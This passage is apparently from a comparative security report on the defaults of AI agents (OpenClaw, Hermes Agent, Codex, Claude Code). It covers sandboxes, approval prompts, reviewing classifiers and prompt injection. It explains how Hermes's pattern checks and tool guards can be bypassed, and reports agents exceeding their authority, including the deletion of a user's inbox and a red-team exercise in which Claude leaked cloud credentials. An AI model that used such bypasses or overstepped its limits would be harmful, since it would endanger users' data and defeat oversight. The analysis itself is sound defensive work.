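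It's also unclear whether exposure was rising or falling. In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, the company's Jeremy Turner says the number of exposed systems usually falls after a first scan as people apply patches, but that OpenClaw's kept growing because new users kept arriving. CyberDesserts reports a sharp fall from a February peak by the end of March. But 63,070 is higher than any early count in the table, so the size of the fall depends on the February figure used.

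These counts don't show what share of operators expose their gateways, because nobody knows how many installations exist. Zhang and colleagues cite project telemetry of more than 40,000 active instances in April. CyberDesserts had counted more reachable hosts than that a few weeks earlier, so the telemetry presumably misses many installations.

Censys found that most of the exposed instances it could reach still required a token before a visitor could use them. SecurityScorecard describes the panels it found as having "full system access", but an attacker would gain that access only after getting past authentication. A reachable gateway with a strong token is still less secure than an unreachable one, because anyone on the internet could try to exploit a flaw in its login.

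### The dispute over the default address

SecurityScorecard blamed the exposure on a default, claiming that OpenClaw listens on `0.0.0.0` (every network interface on the machine) "out of the box" and should have listened on loopback instead. Bitdefender, another security company, repeated the claim. But Censys reported in the same period that OpenClaw listens locally by default. GitLab's advisory database also lists loopback as the gateway's default, in an entry on a flaw in versions up to 2026.2.9.

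Whether SecurityScorecard's claim is correct depends on how the operator installed OpenClaw. It appears to be wrong for an ordinary installation directly on a computer. The GitLab entry covers versions from the time of the scans, and OpenClaw's *Network exposure* still lists loopback as the default on regular hosts.

The claim is right for some Docker installations. The setup script in OpenClaw's Docker guide sets the gateway to `lan`, which listens on all interfaces. This lets a browser on the host computer reach the gateway, which it could not do if the gateway listened only on the container's own loopback interface. The guide is undated, so we can't tell from it whether the script already did this in January. If it did, SecurityScorecard may have tested a Docker installation and described the result as OpenClaw's general default.

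For people who start a container without the script, the default address seems to have changed. One undated edition of OpenClaw's configuration reference gives loopback as the default, with a note on what this means in Docker. Release notes for version 2026.5.10-beta.5 show that by May 2026 OpenClaw chose the address based on whether it detected a container. It still does this, but it refuses to start on an exposed address without authentication.

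Listening on all interfaces in a container doesn't by itself expose the gateway to the internet, because OpenClaw's standalone image doesn't publish a port on the host. The operator normally has to do that. Docker handles traffic to published ports separately from the host's usual firewall rules for incoming connections, so an operator who blocks the port with UFW, a common Linux firewall tool, may wrongly believe it is closed. OpenClaw's maintainers provide firewall rules for this case.

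Hunt.io's data suggest that many operators took a deliberate step that exposed their instances. In a sample of 2,500 addresses, 98.6% of instances ran on cloud or hosting services, where machines often have public addresses. Of all the instances Hunt.io found, only 47.3% used OpenClaw's default port, while 30.1% used port 80 and 18.9% used port 443, the standard ports for websites. Hunt.io interprets the use of these two ports as a sign that operators had put a web server in front of OpenClaw. A gateway that listens only on loopback can still be reached this way, because the web server forwards outside traffic to it.

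Operators don't always make these changes knowingly. In a quick-start guide, the hosting provider E2B tells readers to set the gateway to `lan`, allow insecure authentication and disable the check on a visitor's device. If the reader doesn't supply a token, the sample code uses `my-gateway-token`, which anyone can read in the guide. The example runs OpenClaw in an E2B cloud sandbox, which protects the reader's computer but not the accounts the agent can use. OpenClaw has since retired the setting that disables device checks, so that line of the guide has no effect on current versions.

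### Bugs, malicious add-ons and defaults

Much of the alarm in early 2026 concerned a bug, CVE-2026-25253. According to SecurityScorecard, a malicious link could steal an OpenClaw user's authentication token when clicked, giving the attacker full control of the agent. The attack worked even if the gateway listened only on loopback, the safest network default. The maintainers fixed the bug in version 2026.1.29, released on 29 January.

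A stricter shell default would not have made this fix unnecessary either. Under OpenClaw's current rules, anyone who holds the shared gateway token has administrator rights and can answer approval prompts. If the same was true in January, someone who stole the token could have approved their own commands.

Many operators appear not to have installed the fix. SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% of the deployments it observed as vulnerable to attacks that run code on the machine. It also found that 78% of the control panels still showed one of the two older names, and inferred that most were running versions from before the fix. These operators were exposed because they had not installed the safe version available to them, not because of a bug in that version or a setting they had changed.

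Bugs can also undo a safe network default. GitLab's *OpenClaw's Chrome extension relay binds publicly due to wildcard treated as loopback* (2026) describes a flaw in the component that connects OpenClaw to Chrome. The component treated `0.0.0.0` as a local address, so it could listen on every network interface. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.12. Someone who found such a port in a scan could not easily tell whether a bug, a Docker script or the operator had opened it.

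Malicious add-ons can do harm without exploiting a bug in OpenClaw. Fortune (2026) cites a report by OpenSourceMalware, which found that people had uploaded 14 fake skills within days to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public collection of add-ons. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected the computers of people who installed them. The operator chooses to install such a skill, but OpenClaw's default configuration still matters a great deal because it puts no sandbox between the malicious program and the operator's files.

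The default shell therefore adds to the damage from many attacks that it did not cause, but none of these studies traces a particular loss to it alone. The best candidates for such a loss are the agent's own mistakes, since they require no attacker, bug or change by the operator. Akhond and colleagues cite a news report about a director at Meta who said that her OpenClaw agent had deleted her entire inbox. A sandbox around shell commands might not have saved her email, because the agent had access to the mail account. Requiring her approval before each deletion would have been more likely to help.

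## Hermes Agent: risky commands are checked, but still run on the host

Hermes Agent is an open-source personal agent from Nous Research. The Decoder's *Nous Research releases Hermes Desktop, an open-source AI agent for every platform* describes an assistant with persistent memory and web search that people reach through the terminal, email or chat applications. Like OpenClaw, Hermes assumes one trusted operator and by default runs shell commands on the operator's machine. OpenClaw runs them without a prompt, but Hermes first checks each command for signs of danger.

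Nous Research considers this enough to call the product secure by default. It writes in *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* that "the defaults already do most of the work". Hermes can run commands in several places, called backends, and a table on the same page gives the isolation of the default `local` backend as "None — runs on host". The Decoder mistakenly lists `local` among five backends for "sandboxed execution", and a newcomer could easily make the same mistake.

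### One command, step by step

Suppose an operator asks Hermes to free up disk space, and the model responds with `rm -rf ~/old-project`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. Nous Research's *Security* guide describes how a fresh installation checks such a command.

Hermes first compares the command with a fixed blocklist of catastrophic commands, such as `rm -rf /`, which wipes the whole filesystem. It refuses these whatever the operator has configured or approved, so someone who needs to run one has to do so outside the agent. It also refuses a command if it cannot parse the quotation marks. The command to delete `~/old-project` is not on the blocklist, so it goes on to the next check.

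Hermes Agent next checks the command against the operator's deny rules, which are text patterns such as `git push --force*`. A match blocks the command, with no option to approve it. The list is empty by default, so this check blocks nothing until the operator adds a rule.

Hermes then looks for dangerous patterns. The guide lists about 30, including recursive deletion (such as `rm -rf`), writes to the system folder `/etc`, database commands that drop tables, and downloads that go straight into a shell. Hermes also flags uploads of credential files and invisible characters that would make the command that runs differ from the one a person approved. A command that matches none of these runs immediately, without review by a model or a person.

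In the default mode, `smart`, a second model reviews the flagged command. It can approve a low-risk command once, refuse a clearly dangerous one, or pass an uncertain one to a person. The deletion could therefore go ahead without the operator seeing it. The guide also says that the user "must explicitly approve" any command that matches a pattern, but that is only true in `manual` mode.

If the reviewing model's verdict is uncertain, Hermes shows the command to the operator, who can allow it once, allow the pattern for this session, allow it always, or deny it. If the operator doesn't answer within 300 seconds, Hermes refuses the command and tells the agent not to retry on its own in that turn. The operator can still ask for the deletion in a new message, which starts a new request.

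Hermes thus fails closed when a person doesn't answer, but fails open when a command matches none of its listed patterns. Saltzer and Schroeder's objection to lists of prohibitions applies here, because nobody notices a missing prompt. The documented patterns catch an upload of a password file or an SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines), but not of ordinary documents. If the agent followed the weather page's planted instruction to upload private documents, the upload would run at once.

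### When nobody can answer

In some sessions, no one can respond to a prompt. Hermes has a separate setting for each of the three kinds of session where this happens, and the default for all three is now to refuse.

| Session | Setting | Default when a command would need a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job | `cron_mode` | Refuse |
| One-shot request (`hermes chat -q`) | `single_query_mode` | Refuse |
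| Webhook or API request | `unattended_mode` | Refuse, unless the API client can answer the prompt |

Nous Research says the agent "must find another path" after such a refusal. The agent might leave the folder alone and report back, which is harmless, but it might also delete the folder in a way the patterns don't recognise. If a command matches the operator's deny rules, the agent receives a firmer message not to retry or rephrase it.

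The default for webhook and API sessions seems to be recent. OpenClaw's maintainers reviewed Hermes's source code on 27 August 2026 and found that scheduled and one-shot sessions refused flagged commands, while other unattended sessions could still approve them automatically. OpenClaw competes with Hermes, and its maintainers did not test a running installation, but they named the exact version of the code they read, so others can check the finding.

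### The guards cover tools that the shell can bypass

Nous Research describes both the deny rules and the pattern check as a guardrail against "an honest-but-wrong agent". The patterns catch a plain `rm -r`, but Nous Research says its text matching does not resolve scripts, renamed programs or shell variables, among other things. An attacker therefore has several ways around it.

An agent can bypass the check by accident. Hermes's `execute_code` tool runs Python scripts, which can delete a folder without using a shell command that Hermes would check. In chat and API sessions, Hermes asks for approval of the whole script before running it. When an operator types a request into a local session in the terminal or desktop application, Hermes skips that approval and checks only the shell commands that the script sends through the terminal tool. The operator who wants more disk space might therefore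 be asked to approve `rm -rf` but not a Python script that deletes the same folder.

Other guards apply to particular tools and leave the shell open.

| Guard | What it stops | What a shell command can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Write denylist | The file tools cannot change SSH keys, cloud credentials or Hermes's stored secrets | Overwrite the same files, unless a dangerous pattern catches the command |
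| Read restrictions | The file tools cannot read `.env` files, which often contain passwords, or Hermes's control files | Print their contents |
| Private-address block | The `web_extract` tool cannot fetch pages from the local network | Fetch the same pages with `curl` |

Nous Research says the write denylist reduces accidental damage and gives the model a clear signal to stop, but does not contain a hostile agent.

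The file tools can still write to some sensitive places, including `config.yaml`, which contains the approval settings, and the hooks folder. Hooks are small programs that the gateway loads with its own privileges the next time it starts. Nous Research requires no approval for a new hook, because anyone who can write to that folder can already run code as the operator by editing `config.yaml`. That reasoning makes sense for a person with access to the machine, but it is much less reassuring for the agent, which can write to both places while acting on a stranger's text.

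### Why Hermes skips the checks in a container

An operator can move shell commands off the host by setting the backend to a Docker container, a cloud sandbox or a remote machine. Hermes still checks for dangerous commands on the remote-machine backend, `ssh`, but skips these checks in containers and cloud sandboxes because it treats the container as the security boundary. The operator's own deny rules still apply in both.

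The Docker settings are fairly strict. Hermes removes all but three special system privileges, prevents programs from gaining more, and allows at most 256 processes. By default, it passes none of the host's environment variables into the container, so the API keys often stored in them stay outside. If the model runs `rm -rf` on the wrong folder, it damages the container's files, not the operator's.

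Skipping the checks is harder to justify when the risk is data theft. The Docker flags in the guide leave network access on, whereas OpenClaw's sandbox turns it off by default. If the operator gives the container a project folder or an access token, a manipulated agent can send it out without triggering an approval prompt. Nous Research warns that code in the container can read and leak any credentials the operator forwards.

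This also affects the company's suggested "cautious starting config", which combines the Docker backend with `manual` approval. According to a comment in the file, `manual` lets the operator see every flagged command. But Hermes doesn't flag commands in a container, so the operator would see no prompts for them. The `manual` line takes effect for shell commands only if the operator uses `ssh`, the file's other suggestion.

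The Docker backend also leaves part of Hermes outside the container. According to an undated edition of Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy*, the backend confines shell commands and file tools, but plugins, skills and connections to outside tool servers still run on the host. The policy also lists Python scripts as running on the host, although OpenClaw's August review found that they can run in the configured backend. For an agent that reads the open web or incoming email, Nous Research supports only running the entire Hermes process inside a container or NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox.

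### How approvals and YOLO mode loosen the defaults

When an operator answers "always" to a prompt, Hermes adds an entry to a permanent list and silently approves matching commands in all future sessions. Entries can be as broad as a command name. The example list in the *Security* guide contains just `rm`, which deletes files, and `systemctl`, which controls Linux system services. An operator who answers "always" to avoid confirming the deletion of temporary folders could also approve the deletion of valuable ones.

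Some entries cover an entire class of dangerous commands, and these also apply when nobody is present. A scheduled job that would normally refuse a flagged command runs it if the command's class is on the list. An approval given at the keyboard can therefore weaken protection months later in a webhook session that processes outside data. Removing an entry may not take effect immediately, because a running session can keep the old approval until the operator restarts Hermes.

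A separate command, `hermes approvals suggest`, builds the list more carefully. It finds flagged commands that the operator approved at least twice in the last 90 days, proposes entries, and adds only those the operator selects. It never proposes recursive deletion, even after 100 approvals of `rm -rf build/`. The ordinary prompt offers "always" for the same command, which seems inconsistent.

YOLO mode turns off approval prompts. An operator can enable it with `/yolo` during a session, with `--yolo` at startup or through an environment variable. Hermes displays a reminder while the mode is active. It saves the `/yolo` choice with the session, so the mode survives a restart, but starting a new conversation in a chat application restores the prompts. The setting `approvals.mode: off` turns prompts off for every chat and scheduled job in the operator's profile. The fixed blocklist and the deny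 rules apply even then.

Wang and colleagues observed that permissions widened but did not narrow again. Hermes is a partial exception, because the operator can switch YOLO mode off and approvals for one session expire when that session ends. Permanent approvals remain until somebody edits the list.

Nous Research has also changed the default settings. An older copy of the guide on Gormes's documentation site lists `manual` as the default mode, with a 60-second time limit. Version 2026.7.20 made `smart` the default and introduced deny rules, according to hermes-ai.net's copy of the release notes. The reviewing model may refuse a dangerous command that a tired person would have approved, but it can also approve a flagged command that no person sees. The guide doesn't include error rates for the model, so it is unclear whether the change made operators safer overall.

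### The audit of version 0.8.0

In April 2026, a GitHub user posted an audit of Hermes version 0.8.0 with four critical and nine high-severity findings. OpenClaw's maintainers describe it as static analysis, meaning that the user examined the code without attacking a running system, and stress that the ratings are the user's own. Aurpay's *Hermes Agent Security Risks* (2026) identifies the user as Anic888 and reports that the audit covered 812 Python files and found no malware or backdoors. Aurpay promotes its own cryptocurrency payment service in the same article. It describes the critical findings as follows:

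- On the default backend, the terminal tool passes any command to a shell on the host.
- The `read_file` tool can open any file that the operator's account can, including SSH keys.
- Hermes skips all approval checks in containers.
- The agent writes its own skills, which later sessions load as instructions, so a successful prompt injection can persist.

These are mostly design decisions, and an operator who read the documentation would have known about the first and third. The audit's argument about containers is sound for installations that mount private folders or forward credentials, but "critical" is too strong for a container with neither.

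In a copy dated 18 April, Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (2026) answered several of these points without mentioning the audit. It called host execution "the documented default, not a vulnerability" and rejected reports that a file tool can read something that the terminal can also read. This is consistent, since blocking `read_file` achieves little against an attacker who can use the shell. But it also called the approval system "a core security boundary" and counted a prompt injection that bypassed it as a vulnerability.

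Nous Research soon abandoned that position. Open Agent AI Security (2026), an outside source-code analysis dated 31 May, already cites the rewritten policy. In that policy, Nous Research names the operating system as the only security boundary against an adversarial model. It describes the approval gate as a heuristic that catches "cooperative-mode mistakes, not adversarial output", because no list of prohibited text can cover everything a shell can do.

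The rewritten policy is much more accurate, but operators can now expect less from the project. Nous Research treats a bypass of the approval gate as an ordinary bug and issues no security advisory for it, so an operator who relies on Hermes's approval prompts may never hear that somebody has found a way around them. OpenClaw's maintainers still accept prompt injection as a vulnerability when it gets past one of their policy controls.

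The software has changed a lot since the audit. In its release notes for version 0.9.0, dated 13 April, Nous Research announced the project's "deepest security hardening pass yet". That version fixed a flaw that let a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, bypass the check on sensitive paths, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-7397* (2026). The file tools now refuse to read `.env` files, but the guide lists SSH keys only under the write restrictions. The shell still runs on the host by default, and Hermes still skips the pattern checks in containers. Releasebot's *Nous Research Release Notes* (2026) lists a test build of version 0.23.4 on 25 November, so the audit's totals don't reliably describe the current software.

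OSV's *CVE-2026-82020* (2026) describes a high-severity flaw in version 0.16.0 that let an attacker send a message that made the agent overwrite `auth.json`, where it stores credentials, because the write guard did not cover that file. Version 0.17.0 fixed the flaw, but the current *Security* guide again lists `auth.json` as writable, while Nous Research's page on personal and work machines still lists it as blocked. If the guide is correct, an attacker may be able to overwrite the credentials again.

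It is also hard to judge how Nous Research handles vulnerability reports. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published a record of a low-severity flaw, *CVE-2026-10548* (2026), in which the reporting party states that the company did not respond to an early warning. OpenClaw's maintainers found no public advisories in Hermes's repository in August, compared with hundreds in their own. These counts don't show which product is safer, because a project that publishes more advisories may simply be documenting its flaws more thoroughly.

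### What Hermes is secure against by default

Nous Research has some basis for calling Hermes secure by default. Before the operator configures anything, Hermes has a blocklist, a pattern check, a reviewing model, refusal after a timeout and restrictions on what the file tools can write. It also turns away unknown senders until the operator approves them.

These defaults protect against an agent's own mistakes better than OpenClaw's do. A second model, and perhaps a person, checks a mistaken `rm -rf` before it can delete anything, but the same mistake in a Python script can go unchecked. Hermes can also take snapshots that let the operator undo a deletion, but they are off by default.

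Hermes has configurable security against prompt injection. Nous Research considers only operating-system isolation a boundary, and the operator has to switch it on. Under the company's policy, operators who use the default backend with untrusted input are "operating outside the supported security posture". This includes an operator who installs Hermes, changes nothing and asks it to read a weather page.

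## Codex and Claude Code: a sandbox first or a permission prompt first

Hermes checks the text of a command for danger and then runs it on the host. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands in a sandbox from the first session and asks the user when a command needs something outside it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on the host unless the user turns on a sandbox. It used to ask the user before running nearly every command, but in August 2026 Anthropic began letting a second model decide whether to allow most of them by default.

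### What Codex can do without asking

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of 7 June 2026, Codex combines a sandbox mode, which sets what a command can do, with an approval policy, which sets when Codex must ask. In a folder under version control, Codex recommends the `workspace-write` sandbox mode and the `on-request` approval policy. In other folders it recommends read-only access, and in some setups it stays read-only until the user says they trust the folder.

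Under `workspace-write`, commands can change files in the current folder and in temporary folders such as `/tmp`. OpenAI's *Permissions* gave the same write limits on 2 July. The project's `.git` folder, which holds its version history, stays read-only, as do `.codex` and `.agents`, which can hold the agent's configuration. Hermes, by contrast, lets its file tools rewrite the file containing its approval settings.

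Commands that Codex runs have no network access by default. Web search is a separate tool that normally returns results from an index OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This reduces the agent's exposure to planted instructions, though OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. The default limits mainly restrict writing and network access. According to OpenAI, a user can hide a file of passwords from commands by adding a rule that makes it unreadable.

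The operating system enforces the sandbox. On macOS, Codex runs commands under Seatbelt, a built-in sandboxing framework. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, which gives a program a restricted view of the machine, and seccomp, which filters the requests a program can make to the kernel. On Windows it uses a native sandbox, or the Linux one inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, as of 26 May, any program a command starts inherits the command's limits. A Python script that tries to delete a folder outside the sandbox therefore fails, as `rm -rf` does.

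### How a blocked command becomes a request

If the model wants to download a weather forecast, Codex needs the user's approval because the command requires the network. An unofficial wiki by kjasj on Codex's source code describes the steps. Codex first determines whether the command needs approval to start, then runs it in the sandbox. If the sandbox blocks the command and the policy permits a second attempt, Codex asks the user again and gives a reason for the retry. If the user agrees, Codex reruns the command with an adjusted sandbox or without one.

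This last step makes some approvals broader than they look. If the retry runs without a sandbox, a user who approves an installation because it needs the internet may also give the installer access to files outside the project.

Codex also prompts for approval before some actions that involve no shell command, such as calls to connected apps. It always prompts for tools labelled destructive, which helps only if the tool's maker labelled it correctly.

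A user can turn the prompts off and keep the sandbox by setting the approval policy to `never`. Codex then does what it can within the sandbox's limits. Turning on network access gives commands unrestricted outbound access unless the user also enables a separate proxy with a list of permitted destinations.

Starting with a sandbox doesn't remove all permission prompts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's default mode "requires frequent human approval". They introduced an optional alternative in April 2026, in which a separate agent reviews requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Actions inside the sandbox go ahead without that review. The reviewer refuses critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorization. If the review fails or times out, the action does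 not run. A user can override a refusal for one exact action, but OpenAI notes that the reviewer may refuse again if its policy forbids the override.

### Claude Code's move from prompts to a reviewing model

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code's earlier default as read-only. Claude Code asked before changing a file or running any command except harmless ones such as `echo`. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the reviewing model as an option in March. On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans.

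According to Anthropic's documentation of 24 November, auto mode is the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, starting with version 2.1.283. Sessions fall back to Manual mode if the model doesn't support auto mode or the organization has disabled it. Scripted runs started with `claude -p` also begin in Manual mode. Nobody is present to answer a prompt during these runs, so Claude Code refuses actions that need approval unless the operator has arranged approval in advance.

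| Mode | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| Manual | Asks before most file edits, shell commands and network access |
| `acceptEdits` | Edits files and runs common file commands in the working folder without asking |
| Plan | Explores the project and proposes changes before editing source files |
| Auto | Sends riskier actions to a reviewing model, called the classifier |
| `dontAsk` | Refuses anything that would otherwise need a prompt |
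| `bypassPermissions` | Runs almost everything without checks |

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's own allow, ask and deny rules. It then allows most read-only actions and edits in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. It ignores allow rules that would let any code run, such as one approving every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

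The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the results of those calls, so a planted instruction on a web page cannot reach it directly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that the agent's explanations are also withheld, because they might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Without this information, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or guessed it. Another check scans incoming results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

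By default, the classifier allows read-only web requests, so the forecast download would probably go ahead without a prompt. It should block uploading private documents, downloading and running code in one step, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. After a block, the agent gets a reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode fails closed, so Claude Code refuses an action if the classifier returns no verdict.

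A user can also type "don't push" into the conversation, and the classifier will treat it as a prohibition. But Claude Code may lose that message when it shortens a long conversation. A deny rule is safer because it doesn't depend on the conversation history.

### Why the optional sandbox leaves out the file tools

As of 21 October, Anthropic describes Claude Code's command sandbox as off by default, and users turn it on with `/sandbox`. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux and WSL2, and does not run on native Windows. Sandboxed commands can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They can read most of the computer, including files that contain credentials. The list of permitted internet domains starts empty, and the user or, in auto mode, the classifier must approve each new domain a command needs.

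The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead. This division makes sense because a call to a file tool includes the path, so Claude Code can check it against a rule before opening the file. The text of a shell command contains much less information about which files will be opened. For example, `npm test` may start a program that opens any number of files the command doesn't name.

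An operator who protects a file in only one place can wrongly assume it is safe. A `denyRead` entry in the sandbox settings stops a sandboxed command from printing a password file, but the built-in Read tool can still open it. A permission rule that denies reading applies to both, because Claude Code also adds it to the sandbox's restrictions. The sandbox's list of permitted domains also doesn't limit the built-in web tools.

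Local tool servers and hooks also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. Anthropic does not consider the command sandbox sufficient on its own for fully unattended work. An operator can isolate everything by running the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine.

Even for shell commands, Claude Code's sandbox has two important exceptions by default. One is that if the sandbox cannot start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. OpenClaw fails closed in this situation, which seems better for anyone relying on the protection. Claude Code fails closed only if the user sets `failIfUnavailable`, which makes it exit at startup.

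The other exception applies when the sandbox blocks a command. Claude can retry it outside the sandbox if the user approves in Manual mode or the classifier approves in auto mode. If the user has an allow rule for that command, the retry runs without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` disables these retries. Anthropic warns that sandboxing reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary.

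### Why Anthropic's products have different boundaries

In May 2026 Anthropic explained how it confines Claude in three products. Willison (2026) linked to the account on 30 May and welcomed its detail, because sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly enough for users to know how far to trust them.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* mainly argues that isolation should match the user's ability to supervise the agent. A developer can usually judge a shell command, but an office worker should not have to. The products also need different access.

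| Product | Boundary | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Code needs no access to the user's computer, so the main task is to protect Anthropic's systems and separate its customers |
| Claude Code | Approval on the user's machine, later with an optional sandbox | Developers need their own files and tools, and can usually read the commands |
| Cowork | A virtual machine with its own Linux kernel on the user's computer | Office workers need local files but may not understand shell commands |

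Within weeks of Claude Code's launch, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, meaning that people paid less attention to each permission prompt as the number of prompts grew. It added the sandbox so that routine commands could run without approval.

Other changes followed security reports. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported that Claude Code could process a project's configuration before the user answered "Do you trust this folder?" A hostile project could use this to run code without consent, and approval prompts could not prevent it because the code ran before Claude Code showed one. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer before reading or executing that configuration.

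Cowork originally ran the whole agent in a virtual machine with access only to the user's chosen folder and a Claude settings folder. If the machine failed to start, the user couldn't ask Claude what was wrong, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and kept code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers to the host, partly because some need to communicate with programs there. Anthropic says moving the loop had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still confines the code. The tool servers are a larger exception to that confinement, and company administrators decide which ones to allow.

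A third party then showed that a malicious file in the workspace could make Cowork send other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The egress filter let the traffic through because it went to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork has to reach to work. Anthropic added a check that accepts only requests tied to the user's own session. Any sandbox with a list of permitted domains can have the same weakness, because permitting a domain also permits everything an attacker can do with an account there.

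Stronger isolation also prevented companies' security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring.

One failure in the account came from an internal exercise in February 2026, when a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Its safeguards compare actions with the user's intent, and here the instruction came from the user rather than from an attacker's web page or a hostile file. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outbound network traffic would reliably have stopped it. Codex's default sandbox would have blocked the upload until somebody approved it, though an employee who already trusted the prompt might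 well have approved it.

### How carefully people read prompts

Anthropic has published several figures on approval prompts, all from its own products or research it paid for.

| Figure | How Anthropic obtained it |
|---|---|
| Users approve about 93% of prompts | Telemetry from Claude Code, reported in May 2026 |
| Users approve 97% of prompts | Claude Code usage data, reported in August 2026 |
| Sandboxing reduces prompts by 84% | Anthropic's "internal usage", reported in October 2025 |
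| People refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands | A controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, reported in August 2026 |

The two approval rates come without a sample size or measurement period, so they don't establish that approval rose from 93% to 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness either, because a careful user will approve nearly all of an agent's commands if nearly all of them are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the 3% of permission prompts that users refuse with the 39% of proposed plans they reject. The gap suggests that people engage more with plans, but they can also reject a plan simply because they want different work done.

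Anthropic doesn't explain how it compared sessions with and without the sandbox to get the 84% figure. Its employees may run different commands from other users, and they probably know how to configure the sandbox well. The figure measures interruptions, not how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

Users' settings are better evidence that they want fewer prompts. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules covered all Python or Node programs. Anthropic also reported that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupted the agent more, so some had switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it worked.

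The study with paid testers comes closest to measuring whether permission prompts work. While each tester did coding tasks in a test environment, the research vendor replaced one ordinary prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Only 143 of the 1,053 refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

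The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but the early figure may matter more because most testers approved the dangerous command before they had seen many prompts. Even with fewer prompts, people may still judge them poorly, which is a problem for Codex as well. But the testers had no valuable files at risk, so people working on real projects might be more careful.

### What auto mode catches and misses

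Anthropic gave the same 1,053 commands to auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It caught 800 that a person had approved, and people caught six that it missed. The comparison strongly favours auto mode, but it covers only commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous, and the reported result doesn't include how often auto mode would have blocked harmless commands in the study.

An earlier evaluation measured both kinds of error. Anthropic ran the classifier on three sets of actions.

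| Test set | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| 52 real actions in which Claude exceeded the user's authority | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data | Missed 5.7% |

A fast first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks what the first one flagged. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 real dangerous cases but wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Anthropic accepted a higher miss rate of 17% with both stages in exchange for far fewer interruptions. Even if the 52 cases were a random sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

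Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These results are harder to interpret because a model graded the sessions, and because users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex. The evaluators tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review in Codex. But the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09% even when Claude Code bypassed its permission checks, so most of the difference came from the models. The evaluators used a shared browser integration that left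 out each company's own browser safeguards, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test. The comparison provides little evidence on whether a sandbox or a permission prompt is the better default.

### What each starting point costs

Permission prompts let developers keep using every tool on their machine, since a command can reach a database, a private server or another folder once the user approves it. But they rely on the user's attention, which Anthropic's study suggests is a weak safeguard even at the start of a session.

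A sandbox needs no attention while the work stays inside its limits, but some tools need access that it blocks. In Claude Code's sandbox, Docker commands don't work, most database clients cannot connect even to a permitted server, and Git connections over SSH fail on macOS. The usual remedy is to exclude the command from the sandbox, but the command then runs with the user's full access. For this reason, Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance.

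Auto mode reduces both drawbacks because it lets ordinary tools run on the host and rarely interrupts anyone. But the classifier can misjudge a command, and without a sandbox nothing limits what that command does to the user's files. In May, Anthropic described auto mode as "one layer of defense-in-depth inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one". Its general advice in the same account was to contain the agent's environment first and influence the model's behaviour second. Claude Code's defaults reverse that order, with the classifier on and the sandbox off.

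Users can run the sandbox and the classifier together. Claude then lists the internet hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews them with the command. According to Anthropic, approval opens those hosts for that command only. This keeps the operating system's limits in place without asking a person about every new domain, but developers have to know about `/sandbox` and turn it on.

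## NemoClaw and NanoClaw: the agent starts inside a sandbox

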